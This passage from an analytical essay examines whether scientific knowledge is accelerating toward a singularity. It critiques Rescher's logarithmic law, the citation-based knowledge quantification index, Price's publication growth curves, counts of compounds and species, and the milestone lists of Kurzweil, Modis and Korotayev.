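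The slope of log S is the growth rate of S, so a stock accelerates in the strong sense exactly when its logarithm accelerates in the weak sense. Taking logarithms therefore removes one level of acceleration. The doubly exponential growth that Kurzweil saw in computing becomes exponential after one logarithm and a straight line after two.

A finite-time singularity is much harder to remove. The hyperbola in the first section was S = 25,000 / (2076 − t), and its logarithm is log 25,000 − log(2076 − t). The logarithm grows very slowly, from 2.70 in 2026 to 3.40 in 2066, 4.40 in 2075 and about 7 a day before 2076. But it still becomes infinite in 2076, and taking a second logarithm doesn't change the date.

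The infinity disappears only on a scale that has an upper limit. On the scale 1 − 1/S, for example, the same history is a straight line that reaches 1 in 2076, although the formula still stops applying at that date. People who predict a finite-time singularity therefore need weaker assumptions about how knowledge is measured than people who merely say that progress is exponential.

### Rescher's logarithmic law

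The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued for the logarithm over other possible relabellings. In *Epistemology* (2003), he defines information as any collection of supposedly correct statements, and knowledge as the significant part of it. He estimates the amount of information, I, by the bulk of the literature, and measures the significance of a new item by the share it adds to what was already there, ΔI/I. Adding up those shares as the literature grows gives the integral of dI/I, which is log I, so knowledge, K, is the logarithm of information.

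His worked example uses the formula K = log(cI), where K is knowledge, I is information and the constant c is 0.1. By this formula, 100 units of information contain 1 unit of knowledge, 1,000 contain 2, 10,000 contain 3 and 100,000 contain 4. Each new unit of knowledge requires ten times as much information as the last. Doubling knowledge from 2 to 4 means squaring cI, from 100 to 10,000.

Rescher mistakenly writes that doubling knowledge requires quadrupling information, which his own example contradicts. Quadrupling information adds 0.6 units of knowledge whatever the starting point. This would double knowledge only if knowledge grew as the square root of information.

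Even the squaring rule depends on an arbitrary choice. If we measure the literature in pages instead of papers, at ten pages to a paper, every value of K goes up by 1, so a doubling from 2 to 4 becomes a rise from 3 to 5. We can cancel the change by adjusting c, but the theory doesn't fix its value. Rescher's K is therefore an interval scale, which can support claims about the speed of progress but not claims that knowledge has doubled.

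According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, the law's main consequence is that exponential growth of information yields only linear growth of knowledge. Rescher thought the pace of growth depends on how important a finding must be to count. He estimated that the scientific literature has doubled about every 15 years and important results perhaps every 30, while crucial insights have arrived at a constant pace. Over two centuries, those rates would multiply the literature by about 10,000 and the important results by about 100.

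The weak point is the definition of significance, since the logarithm follows directly from it. Einstein's first paper on special relativity was about thirty pages long, a negligible share of the physics literature of 1905. Rescher also offers a better standard, which is how much of the textbook we would have to rewrite if we gave up a claim. The paper was enormously important by that standard, but the standard does not lead to a logarithm.

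In his later book *Epistemetrics*, Rescher names the law after the historian Edward Gibbon, who remarked that a year is perhaps a tenth of one's remembered life at twenty and no more than a fortieth at fifty. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't help Rescher, because Gibbon was describing how long a year feels, and a year's actual length doesn't change with age.

### Testing the law on the nineteenth century

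*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (Wagner-Döbler, 2001) tested the law on publication data from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The data fitted Rescher's principle except in the early phases of each discipline, where a square-root law, under which quadrupling information doubles knowledge, seemed to work better. As Rescher predicted, output grew more slowly the higher the standard of quality, with no difference between mathematics and physics.

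Two other results fit less well. The relation between the number of people working and the number of first-rate contributors fluctuated widely, which Wagner-Döbler took as a sign that science moves in cycles. Counts of new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics showed constant or increasing returns.

Whether we find acceleration since the nineteenth century can therefore depend on what we count. For the same mathematicians in the same decades, returns diminish if we count outstanding people but not if we count theorems. A theorem is arguably closer to a piece of knowledge than a person is, though many theorems are trivial.

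A reviewer of *Epistemetrics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that Rescher's conception of knowledge shifts from informative truth to systematised information to high-quality information, and doubts that one law could cover all three. The reviewer also questions his use of citations to measure importance. Rescher treats ideas as tools and values a tool by how often people use it, but a tool uniquely suited to a rare job may matter more than an interchangeable one in daily use. Authors may also cite someone at length because they regard him as a charlatan. Rescher can avoid these problems by imagining an ideal treatise that gives each idea the space it deserves, but then someone has to judge each idea's importance before counting anything.

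The reviewer also doubts Rescher's claim that new discoveries always make science more complex, because a new concept such as electromagnetism can remove old complications. Newton's unification raises the same problem. Rescher's evidence for growing complexity includes an official American register of physicists, which listed 90 specialties in 1954 and 210 in 1970. That is growth of about 5.4% a year, slightly faster than the 5% he gives for the literature. But if complexity grew only as the logarithm of information, as he holds, the list should have grown far more slowly. The number of specialties also depends on how finely the register's compilers choose to divide the subject.

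### The knowledge quantification index

A group based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has tried to measure knowledge from the pattern of citations between papers. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure, the knowledge quantification index (KQI), in *Quantifying knowledge from the perspective of information structurization*.

The index uses entropy, which in information theory is the average number of yes-or-no answers, or bits, needed to identify one item among many. Identifying one of four equally likely items takes 2 bits. If the items fall into groups whose members share part of their address, the average can drop, in one of the group's illustrations to 1.5 bits. The structure has saved 0.5 bits, and Wang and colleagues call that saving knowledge. For a whole citation network, the index is

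K = H¹ − Hᵀ,

where H¹ is the Shannon entropy, which ignores the structure, and Hᵀ is the structural entropy, which takes it into account.

In practice the calculation has three steps:

1. Give each paper a volume, which is the number of papers that cite it plus a share of the volumes of those papers. A paper with five references passes a fifth of its volume to each.
2. Calculate each paper's score by adding −(V/dW) log₂(V/dU) over all its references. Here V is the paper's volume, d is its number of references, U is the volume of the reference in question and W is the total volume of the network.
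3. Add up the scores of all the papers.

Wang and colleagues connect this to the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief. They treat later citations of a paper as standing for truth, because these show that other researchers accept it, and the paper's references as standing for justification. The analogy is loose, because researchers can cite a mistake for decades, and a citation that refutes a paper counts the same as one that builds on it. The group acknowledges that the index ignores the value of individual citations.

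As a check, they looked at where winners of the Nobel prize in economics ranked among authors. All of them were in the top thousandth by KQI, compared with 51.7% by the h-index, a common measure based on citation counts. This is good evidence that the index can pick out influential authors, but not that its totals for 1950 and 2020 can be compared, which a claim about growth requires.

### Linear growth since 1920

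Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, applied the KQI to 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020, linked by 1.76 billion citations, and to 7.6 million American patents from 1976 to 2020. They rebuilt the citation network for each year and calculated its KQI. They then fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the first 70% of each series and extended both over the remaining 30%.

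The number of publications grew exponentially, but KQI grew almost in a straight line. The same was true of patents, whose numbers grew more slowly, and of the separate disciplines. About 9% of publications accounted for 91% of the total KQI.

The publications go back to 1800, but Kang and colleagues calculated the index only from 1920 for publications and from 1990 for patents, because earlier citations were too sparse to form a connected network. The study therefore can't show whether anything changed in the nineteenth century.

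Within individual fields, growth consists of several straight segments separated by inflection points, where the slope changes. Physics has inflection points around 1954, 1976 and 2004, and mathematics around 1949, 1963 and 1977. Molecular biology has one in 1955, two years after the discovery of the double helix. Inflection points don't always match known breakthroughs so well. Artificial intelligence and machine learning have none after the 1970s, despite the rise of deep learning, though pattern recognition has one around 2013 and natural language processing has one around 2015.

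Kang and colleagues found that inflection points were more likely when a field had produced a highly disruptive paper, meaning one that later authors cite without also citing its references. They suggest that these sudden changes of slope create an illusion of exponential growth. But if each straight segment is steeper than the last, the series as a whole is accelerating in the weak sense.

### Whether the index had to grow linearly

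The index might grow linearly whatever happens to knowledge. The entropy of n items can't exceed log n, and if the number of papers grows exponentially, log n grows linearly.

The Methods section of Kang and colleagues shows that the index's maximum depends on the length of citation chains as well as on the size of the network, so the suspicion is not quite right. If every paper had only one reference, the index could not exceed the logarithm of the number of citations, which is about 31 bits for the full network. But the calculation divides each paper among all its references, then divides those pieces among the references' own references. The average paper in the data has about eight references, so each round of division can add about three more bits.

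This doesn't resolve the problem with the result, because citation chains also tend to lengthen steadily. If researchers typically cite work that is about ten years old, a chain gains roughly one link per decade. Exponential growth in papers and steady lengthening of chains would each raise the ceiling linearly. A ceiling doesn't determine the actual value, but linear growth is to be expected from a network that grows this way.

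Suppose we discovered a second civilisation with a scientific literature exactly as large as ours, with the same citation structure but entirely different subjects. By any ordinary reckoning, the knowledge available to us would double. According to the formula, however, KQI would rise by only about one bit, whether it had been 5 or 50, because the index measures an average saving per citation, which doesn't double when the network doubles in size.

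The group's own theory supports the same conclusion. *Exploring the Disproportion Between Scientific Productivity and Knowledge Amount* (Fu, Kang and colleagues, 2021) analyses a model network in which new papers are more likely to cite papers that already have many citations. It derives linear growth of the index from polynomial growth in the number of papers. Fu and colleagues present this as an explanation of the linear trend. But since the index grows linearly even in a model whose papers have no content, we can infer little about ideas from its linear growth in the real network.

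The index contains some information beyond the number of papers. Kang and colleagues report that publication counts show no distinctive change around the inflection points, so the slope must depend on something in the pattern of citations. The straight line is also weak evidence against a nearby finite-time singularity, which would show up as a steepening curve even on a logarithmic scale. For the hyperbola ending in 2076, the slope of the logarithm nearly triples between 1920 and 2020. But a straight line on an index that behaves like a logarithm is compatible with exponential growth in the stock of knowledge.

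A different proxy, the number of new, unique phrases in paper titles, gives a similar result without using entropy. According to *Growth Rates of Knowledge* (2022), this number grows roughly linearly, with signs of a gradual slowdown at the end. This is useful because a count of phrases doesn't have to follow a logarithm. But a new phrase may be only a new name for an old idea, and a unification such as Newton's might introduce very few new phrases.

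### Sixty-one conjectures

Kang and colleagues also looked for evidence that didn't depend on KQI. They collected 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 and recorded the time between each one's formulation and its proof. They then averaged the times for conjectures proved in the same year, which left 32 data points. They found no significant change in these times using rank correlations or two statistical tests for a trend, and concluded that human understanding has been growing at a steady pace.

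The waiting time between a conjecture and its proof is a poor measure of pace, because it depends on which conjectures mathematicians happen to prove. The list has two proofs for 1998, of the dodecahedral conjecture after 55 years and of Kepler's conjecture on stacking spheres after 387. Their average wait is 221 years. The four proofs listed for 2003 came after an average of about 23 years, but that doesn't mean mathematics was almost ten times slower in 1998.

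A burst of progress could look like a slowdown. Suppose mathematicians normally prove four conjectures a year, each 20 years old. Then a new method lets them prove another four in the same year, each a century old. Output has doubled, but the average waiting time has tripled from 20 years to 60. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, after 167 years, would also raise the average.

Counting the proofs, however, shows neither a steady pace nor clear acceleration. The list has 10 from each of the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, 19 from the 2000s and 9 from the 2010s. These numbers also depend on what the compilers included. The compilers started from a Wikipedia list and took advice from experts, so famous conjectures were more likely to be included than obscure ones.

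The choice of conjectures also distorts the waiting times. A conjecture from 1990 is included only if someone proved it within about thirty years, whereas one from 1850 could have taken more than a century. A better measure would be the share of conjectures open at the start of each year that mathematicians settled by the end of it. Calculating that would require data on conjectures that are still open or were disproved, which Kang and colleagues left out.

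## Counts of scientists, papers, patents and things found

Knowledge has no agreed unit, so people who want to show that it is accelerating usually count something else. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, the American historian Henry Adams wrote that nineteenth-century society had agreed to measure its progress by coal output, and that world output had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900.

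Adams meant the power people got from coal, not its weight. He estimated that a ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. Doubling every ten years over that period multiplies power by 64, so the weight of coal would have grown only 16- to 21-fold, doubling about every 14 or 15 years. Adams added that in 1905 anyone could hire 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean, and that halving this figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835. But he didn't compare the result with a real ship of 1835, so the example doesn't test his rule.

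Doubling every ten years is exponential growth of about 7.2% a year, which is acceleration only in the weak sense. Adams arrived at acceleration in the strong sense by guesswork. He had no statistics for the eighteenth century, but suggested a doubling time of fifty or perhaps twenty-five years, since "theory may assume what it likes". He also proposed a "formula of squares", in which each century's force is the square of the previous century's. A force of 10 becomes 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. This is doubly exponential growth, like Kurzweil's, but Adams picked the formula because it was "simple and convenient" and said that any other would do as well.

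The twentieth century is an out-of-sample test of the ten-year rule. Doubling every ten years for another century would have multiplied the world's power by about 1,000. World energy use grew roughly tenfold, and gains in engine efficiency were too small to account for the difference. Adams had expected Americans of the year 2000 to control unlimited power, though he also wrote that if the human mind behaved like a vegetable, it must reach its limits of growth.

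### Price's journals

Derek de Solla Price, an English physicist and historian of science, found that the scientific literature had grown exponentially. In the late 1940s he was teaching at Raffles College in Singapore and had a full set of the Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society at home. According to Decoding the Heavens' *The father of scientometrics* (2010), he read through the volumes from 1665 onwards and kept them in stacks on his bedside shelves, with an equal span of years in every stack. The height doubled from one stack to the next. He then found the same pattern in modern journals.

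In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965), Price reported that scientific literature and manpower had doubled every 10 to 15 years since Newton's time, and had grown by a factor of a little under a million in nearly 300 years. Only the slow end of that range fits his total, because over 300 years doubling every 15 years multiplies a quantity by about a million, while doubling every 10 years multiplies it by about a billion.

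Derek de Solla Price's most famous line, from *Little Science, Big Science*, is that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive now. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and each lives for another 45 after starting work, seven-eighths of all scientists up to any date are alive at that date, not just in the 1960s. The New York Review of Books pointed out that this had been true from the beginning.

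Price also tried to explain the steady growth, but his argument is circular. He reasoned that an average paper receives about one citation a year and a new paper cites about 12 earlier ones, so every 12 existing papers produce one new paper a year, which is growth of about 8%. The citation rate he started from, however, depends on the growth rate. If the literature grew at only 4% a year and each paper still had 12 references, the average paper would receive about half a citation a year, and the same reasoning would give 4%.

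His well-known graph of journals has a different weakness. Lehigh University's *Number of Journals* notes that it counts all the journals founded by each date, including those that had already closed. Price suggested that a growth rate of 7% might combine a birth rate of 17% with a death rate of 10%. If those rates stay constant, the number ever founded is always about 2.4 times the number still publishing, and both grow at 7%. But if journals started closing faster, the graph would not show it.

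Price did not think raw counts measured what mattered. He estimated that about half of all papers are written by a core group whose size is the square root of the total number of authors. Out of a million scientists, 1,000 would write half the literature, and probably 70 to 80% of the important part. If the number of authors doubles every 10 to 15 years, this core doubles every 20 to 30. The New York Review of Books gives a doubling time of twenty years for very good work. Price also conjectured that a field's stature is measured by the logarithm of its number of papers or authors, because going from 100 papers to 200 seems about as hard for an author as going from one to two. This anticipates Rescher's logarithmic law.

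### The forecast of a ceiling

Price was sure that science's exponential growth would level off into a logistic curve. He wrote in 1963 that science had already grown by five orders of magnitude, and that growing by another two would require two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. "Scientific doomsday is therefore less than a century distant," he concluded, in a passage reproduced by Today in Science History. The Scientist's *Science's Go-Go Growth* quotes him wondering whether more than 250 years of growth had been "a sort of adolescent stage".

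By 1965 he thought growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling short of the old trend since about 1950. He expected a virtual breakdown 30 to 45 years after 1950, because the change from free growth to saturation takes about three doubling times. He added that developing countries might keep the world total growing at its usual rate.

Spending looked even less sustainable. *Towards a Science of Science* (1966) reports that American spending on research and development had risen by 13% a year for 13 years and would reach 3.2% of national product in 1965. If the economy grew by 5% a year and research spending kept rising by 13%, research would take up all of the national product by about 2012. The physicist David Goodstein later argued more generally, in *The Big Crunch* (1994), that science can't expand exponentially forever.

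Price thought a field that reaches its ceiling may become chaotic, die out, or reorganise around new technology and grow exponentially again. Ekers (2010), in *Big and Small*, concludes that any field that stopped growing exponentially has died out, so all active fields are still growing exponentially, though he calls this conclusion rather simplified. If this is even partly true, a survey of today's active fields would find exponential growth regardless of how science as a whole had grown.

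### Papers since the seventeenth century

The best long series comes from *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020), which combines four publication databases, the oldest going back to 1665, and runs to 2018. The paper fits straight lines to the logarithm of the cumulative number of publications up to each year, and estimates from the data where one line ends and the next begins.

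A single line gives growth of 4.10% a year, with a doubling time of 17.3 years. Several lines fit far better:

| Period | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

The growth rate of the literature roughly doubled early in the nineteenth century, fell around 1881 and rose again around 1952, but did not regain its earlier peak. The literature therefore grew faster in percentage terms in 1850 than in 2000. The number of papers added each year has risen enormously, so papers show acceleration in the weak sense, but not in the strong sense after 1815, the period when it would matter most to the claim that a singularity began in the nineteenth century.

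The break around 1810 may be partly an artifact of the data, which weakens it as evidence that something began then. Only one of the four databases, Dimensions, has counts for the years before 1805. The other three start in 1805, 1866 and 1905, and Bornmann and colleagues estimated their earlier years statistically. The break therefore comes just after a second database begins to supply real counts. In the technical sciences, growth jumps from 3.29% a year to 22.78% between 1793 and 1810, which would multiply the literature by about 33 in 17 years, most of them years of war in Europe. Bornmann and colleagues leave this figure for future studies to explain. A change in what the databases cover seems more likely than a real 33-fold expansion.

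They also tested a logistic curve. It fitted all publications worse than a single exponential did. It fitted the physical and technical sciences slightly better, but there both curves fitted so much worse than a series of exponentials that the comparison means little. The test used one logistic curve for the whole period, so it can't show whether growth since 1952 has begun to level off.

*A Century of Science* (Dong and Shen, 2017) uses a single source, Microsoft Academic Graph, with 89 million papers from 1900 to 2015. It finds that the yearly number of papers doubled every 12 years, with dips around 1915 and 1940 for the two world wars. That is growth of about 5.9% a year, or about 770-fold over the period. Bornmann and colleagues' rates for the same years imply growth of about 210-fold. Microsoft found its papers by searching the web, so it may have missed many older ones, which would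 make growth look faster.

A third estimate does suggest recent acceleration in the strong sense. Baker and Powell (2024), in *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year*, put the doubling time since 1900 at 10 to 15 years, but growth since 1980 at 8 to 9% a year, a doubling every eight or nine years. Bornmann and colleagues, who used more databases, found no such break after 1952. Their cumulative totals respond slowly to change, but forty years of growth at 8 or 9% should have been visible in them.

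Whichever estimate is right, the breakdown Price predicted did not happen when he expected. British publications grew by 8.65% a year from 1959 to 1983 and by 6.42% a year from 1983 to 2016, still faster than in the second half of the nineteenth century. *Is More Science Really Less Science?* (Baker, Powell and colleagues, 2025) calls his prediction "strikingly false" because mainstream journals now publish about 3.5 million papers a year in science, technology and medicine. It attributes this growth to the worldwide expansion of universities, which supplied both researchers and places for them to work.

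This verdict is a little harsh, because Price's century runs until 2063 and he had allowed for growth in developing countries. His arithmetic about people still holds. Dong and Shen count 53 million authors between 1900 and 2015 and find that the number publishing in a year doubled every 11 years. If the total number of authors kept doubling at that pace, it would roughly equal the world's population by 2100.

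### What a paper count leaves out

The number of papers grew mainly because the number of scientists did. Over 115 years, the number of authors doubled every 11 years, a total increase of about 1,400-fold. Papers grew 770-fold, so the number of papers per author fell by nearly half. The average author's name still appeared on about two papers a year because the average number of authors per paper tripled. If three people write three papers together, each has three publications, although the team has produced only one paper per person.

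Bornmann and colleagues cite a similar result from Fanelli and Larivière, who followed the early careers of more than 40,000 scientists and found that individual output, adjusted for co-authorship, had not risen and had mostly declined. The growth in papers therefore comes mostly from growth in the number of scientists.

Researchers can also split one finding among several papers, each containing what critics call the least publishable unit. If the number of papers per finding had doubled between 1952 and 2008, splitting alone would account for the whole increase in the growth rate from 3.78% to 5.08%. The Fanelli and Larivière result makes splitting unlikely to be the main cause of two centuries of growth, but it doesn't rule out an effect of this size, because scientists may have divided each finding among more papers while making fewer findings.

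The number of patents depends on the law as well as on invention. Patents seem closer to results, since each is supposed to describe something new that works, but inventors apply for more of them when fees fall or rules loosen. In Britain, applications jumped when Parliament made patents much cheaper in 1852 and again in 1883, so those jumps aren't evidence of bursts of invention. Courts and patent offices also change what counts as patentable. A series that spans several such changes can show how inventors responded to the law, but researchers can't use it to date an acceleration in invention unless they first remove the law's effects.

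*The (r)evolution of chemical space and molecular modeling* reports that ChEMBL, a public collection of molecules with known biological activity, has gained an average of 70,368 molecules per release since 2009. That number depends partly on how often the curators publish a release. The number of publications can also affect how fast ideas appear to spread. In *Going beneath the shoulders of giants*, della Briotta Parolo, Kujala and colleagues (2019) traced chains of citations through about 35 million publications and found that fields had been sharing knowledge faster for several decades, but that the growing number of publications could explain the increase. Their model treats every publication as containing the same amount of information, as a paper count does.

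Language models add a newer distortion by making papers quicker to write. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) say that the way researchers produce papers is changing rapidly and that science policy should respond. Suppose that over five years these tools led researchers to write a third more papers about the same findings. Yearly output that would have grown at 5.08% would grow at about 11.3% instead, and its doubling time would drop from 14 years to under seven. This could look like a structural break on a graph. Growth would return to 5.08% once everyone had adopted the tools, but yearly output would stay a third higher than it would have been without them.

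The long series described above end between 2015 and 2018, before language models were in general use, so the models did not contribute to their growth. Anyone who extends the series to 2026 will have to distinguish growth in findings from growth in the amount of text.

### New chemical substances

Chemists can count new compounds instead of papers. *Exploration of the chemical space and its three historical regimes* (Llanos, Leal and colleagues, 2019) found that the number of new compounds reported each year grew by 4.4% a year from 1800 to 2015, and that the world wars did not alter this trend. At that rate, the number doubles every 16 years and was about 10,000 times as high in 2015 as in 1800.

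This is the clearest case of exponential growth in the subject, with annual output rising throughout at a steady percentage rate. Restrepo (2020), a member of the same team, divides the history of chemistry into a period of mostly inorganic substances that ended around 1860, a century of organic chemistry guided by theories of molecular structure, and a period since 1980 in which compounds of metals and carbon became prominent. Output became less erratic from one period to the next, but its growth rate didn't increase. The series therefore gives no date for the start of a singularity, unless it came before 1800, when the series begins.

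Each new compound may add less knowledge than an old one did. *Spaces of mathematical chemistry* explains how chemists kept up the pace. They rarely combine more than three starting materials, and very often they combine a new substance with a familiar one, such as acetic anhydride or methyl iodide, whose reactions they understand well. This produces new molecules efficiently, but many of them will closely resemble known ones. Llanos and colleagues likewise found that most new compounds belong to a restricted set of chemical compositions.

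*The expansion of chemical space in 1826 and in the 1840s prompted the convergence to the periodic system* reports that the substances in its records contained 9 elements in 1800 and 60 in 1868. The periodic table now has 118, so the number of elements has not quite doubled since 1868, while the yearly number of new compounds has doubled about nine times. Chemists learn far more from a new element than from one more compound, and measured by new elements, chemistry's best years were in the nineteenth century.

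### New species

A 2025 study by the biologist John Wiens and three colleagues suggests that new species are being discovered faster than ever, according to the University of Arizona's *New species are now being discovered faster than ever before, study suggests*. The study examined the history of species descriptions, covering roughly 2 million species, and found an average of more than 16,000 new ones a year from 2015 to 2020, according to PCT's *New Species Being Discovered Faster Than Ever, Study Finds*.

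That is a record speed but a low growth rate. Adding 16,000 species a year to 2 million is growth of 0.8%, which would double the total in almost 90 years. Linnaeus described more than 10,000 species of plants and animals in the eighteenth century. Reaching 2 million from there in about 250 years required average growth of roughly 2.1% a year, so the present rate is well under half the average. SciTechDaily quotes Wiens as saying that 15% of all known species have been discovered in the past 20 years, which also works out at about 0.8% a year.

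Even the rate of species description has not risen steadily. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are discovering new species faster than ever, study finds* reports that it did not pass its early twentieth-century high until after 2008, so for about a century it did not accelerate beyond that peak even in the weak sense. The count also depends heavily on the source. *How Many Species Are There on Earth and in the Ocean?* found only about 6,200 new species a year over the two decades before 2011, so combining its figure with the 16,000 a year for 2015 to 2020 would make discovery appear to nearly triple within a few years.

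The discovery of European animal species has accelerated more steadily. *New Species in the Old World* divides the curve of discoveries since 1758 into three segments, each steeper than the last, and finds that biologists now describe over four times as many species a year as they did two centuries ago. That increase averages about 0.7% a year, compared with 4.4% for chemicals. The study attributes the curve's shape to two opposing processes. New species become harder to find as more of them are known, but biologists also get better tools for collecting them and telling them apart.

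Discovery can stop accelerating where there are few things to find. Biologists describe about 12 new species a year that live only at deep-sea hydrothermal vents, and *Taxonomic efforts in deep sea hydrothermal vents are approaching total coverage* finds that this rate is not increasing and the total is nearing a ceiling. More species remain to be found across life as a whole, but *How Many Species* estimates a total of about 8.7 million, which allows only about two more doublings of the 2 million known today.

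*Tracking scientific discovery of avian phylogenetic diversity over 250 years* measures how much evolutionary history each newly discovered bird species adds, using the lengths of the branches in the birds' family tree. The more distantly a species is related to those already known, the longer the branch it adds. By 1825 naturalists had found nearly half of the evolutionary history known today, about 25 years before they had found half of the species.

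The average amount of evolutionary history that a new bird species adds fell by 0.77% a year, which reduces it to about a seventh of its original size over 250 years. Bird discoveries have picked up slightly in recent decades, but the total evolutionary history they represent has not grown any faster. To keep adding the same amount each year, ornithologists would have to describe about 0.8% more new species each year.

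## Lists of great discoveries and turning points

Counting species or compounds gives a minor find the same weight as a major one. An alternative is to list only the great turning points, date them and measure the gap between each one and the next. Many writers take shrinking gaps as a sign that progress as a whole is accelerating.

If 50 years pass between one turning point and the next, the rate is one-fiftieth of a turning point a year. This makes sense only if all the events on the list are about equally important, because each event counts once, whether it is the Internet or the origin of life.

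### Kurzweil's chart and Modis's list

The best-known example is "Countdown to Singularity", a chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and its vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the events fall close to a straight line, with the gaps shrinking from billions of years to decades. Kurzweil took the line as evidence for his law of accelerating returns.

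He based one version of the chart on a list by Theodore Modis, whose doubts about exponential growth are described in the first section. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), Modis merged 302 dates from thirteen lists, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, one from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and one by the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer. Modis reduced them to 28 milestones, starting with the big bang and ending with the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he treated as a single milestone dated 1995.

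To measure complexity, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and he assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important. The complexity a milestone adds is then a constant divided by the time until the next one, so halving that time doubles the complexity by definition. His complexity figures therefore contain no information except the dates.

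He fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to these figures, using each milestone's number in the list instead of its year. The logistic fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30% for the exponential, and it put the fastest change around 1990. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that the same figures can be read as the first half of a logistic curve or as the approach to a singularity.

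In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update*, Modis writes that the exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but that none came. The logistic curve put the next one around 2033. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, 28 years after the Internet. That gap is closer to the logistic's prediction of 38 years than to the exponential's 13. The exponential would have been closer if he had dated AI to 2012, when deep learning began to win image-recognition contests.

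### Korotayev's hyperbola

In Moscow, the physicist Alexander Panov compiled a similar list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", starting with the origin of life and ending with the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. He plotted the rate of these events instead of the gaps between them. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, plotted Modis's list the same way and fitted a curve to each list.

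| | Modis's list, as Kurzweil used it | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 27 | 20 |
| First event | Milky Way, 10 billion years ago | Life, 4 billion years ago |
| Rate in year t | 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003 | 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

R² is the share of the variation that a formula accounts for, so both fits are almost perfect. Since the exponents are close to 1, Korotayev drops them and writes the first formula as 2.054/(2029 − t), a hyperbola with a finite-time singularity in 2029. He complains that Kurzweil consistently calls the pattern exponential.

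Korotayev is right about this, and the confusion arose from plotting the rate against event number instead of time. Suppose that successive gaps between events last 800, 400, 200 and 100 years. The rate doubles from one event to the next, so it grows exponentially if we plot it against the event's number, as Modis did. In calendar time, however, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and if the pattern continues, all later events fall within the century after the 100-year gap.

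Korotayev thinks the dates of 2027 and 2029 indicate an inflection point after which change slows down, and that the slowdown has already begun. He doesn't expect technology to speed up without limit in 2029. He points out that world population followed nearly the same curve, which von Foerster found, but left it in the early 1970s, decades before the curve's singularity date.

His formula has done badly since 1995, judging by Modis's newer list. Starting from the Internet, it predicts further milestones around 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, but Modis counts only one, AI in 2023. This agrees with Korotayev's conclusion, if one accepts Modis's opinion of what counts as a milestone.

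### A hyperbola from spacing alone

Suppose a compiler chooses events so that each is about half as old as the one before. After an event of age T, the next has age T/2, so the gap between them is T/2 and the rate of events is 2/T. This is Korotayev's formula with a constant of 2 instead of 2.054, and it follows from the spacing alone.

A 40-year-old could produce the same curve by listing the main events of her life: her birth 40 years ago, a move 20 years ago, a wedding 10 years ago, a new job 5 years ago and a holiday 2.5 years ago. Her life would appear to accelerate hyperbolically and reach a singularity on the day she wrote the list.

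Any fixed ratio, not only 2, produces a hyperbola, and changing the ratio changes only the constant. If an event of age T is r times as old as the next, the gap between them is T(1 − 1/r) and the rate is r/(r − 1) divided by T. The average ratio in Modis's list is about 2.1, which gives a constant of 1.9. Panov calculated a ratio of 2.67 for his own list, which gives 1.6. Korotayev's constant for Panov's list is higher, at 1.886, largely because it goes with an exponent of 1.01, and the extra 0.01 matters over four billion years. With an exponent of exactly 1, Panov's dates give a constant of about 1.7.

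The spacing doesn't need to be very regular either. The gaps in Modis's list range from a third of an event's age to three-quarters of it. R² is still 0.999 because the ages span eight powers of ten, from ten billion years to less than a century, and an error of a factor of two is tiny compared with that range. Any list with about three events per power of ten would fit about as well.

The estimated singularity date depends almost entirely on the last few entries, because moving that date by thirty years barely changes how long before it a Stone Age event happened. Modis put modern physics at 1900, nuclear energy and DNA at 1950, and the Internet at 1995. With Korotayev's constant, the gap from 1900 to 1950 gives a singularity in 2003, and the gap from 1950 to 1995 gives one in 2042. The 28 years from the Internet to AI give 2053.

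The lists provide few data on the period since the nineteenth century began. Modis and Panov each have only three milestones between 1800 and 2000, so a curve can fit four billion years very well and still provide very little evidence about the last two hundred. Modis found that the latest burst of acceleration ran from the Renaissance to about 1900, centred on the steam engine, and that complexity then grew at a high but fairly constant rate during the twentieth century.

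### Whether the spacing comes from history or memory

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a list of historical turning points and then explained why he distrusted it. His *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* counts back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. It places the start of modern humans' spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, the invention of the bow and arrow at 256 lifetimes, and so on down to personal computers and the Web at half a lifetime.

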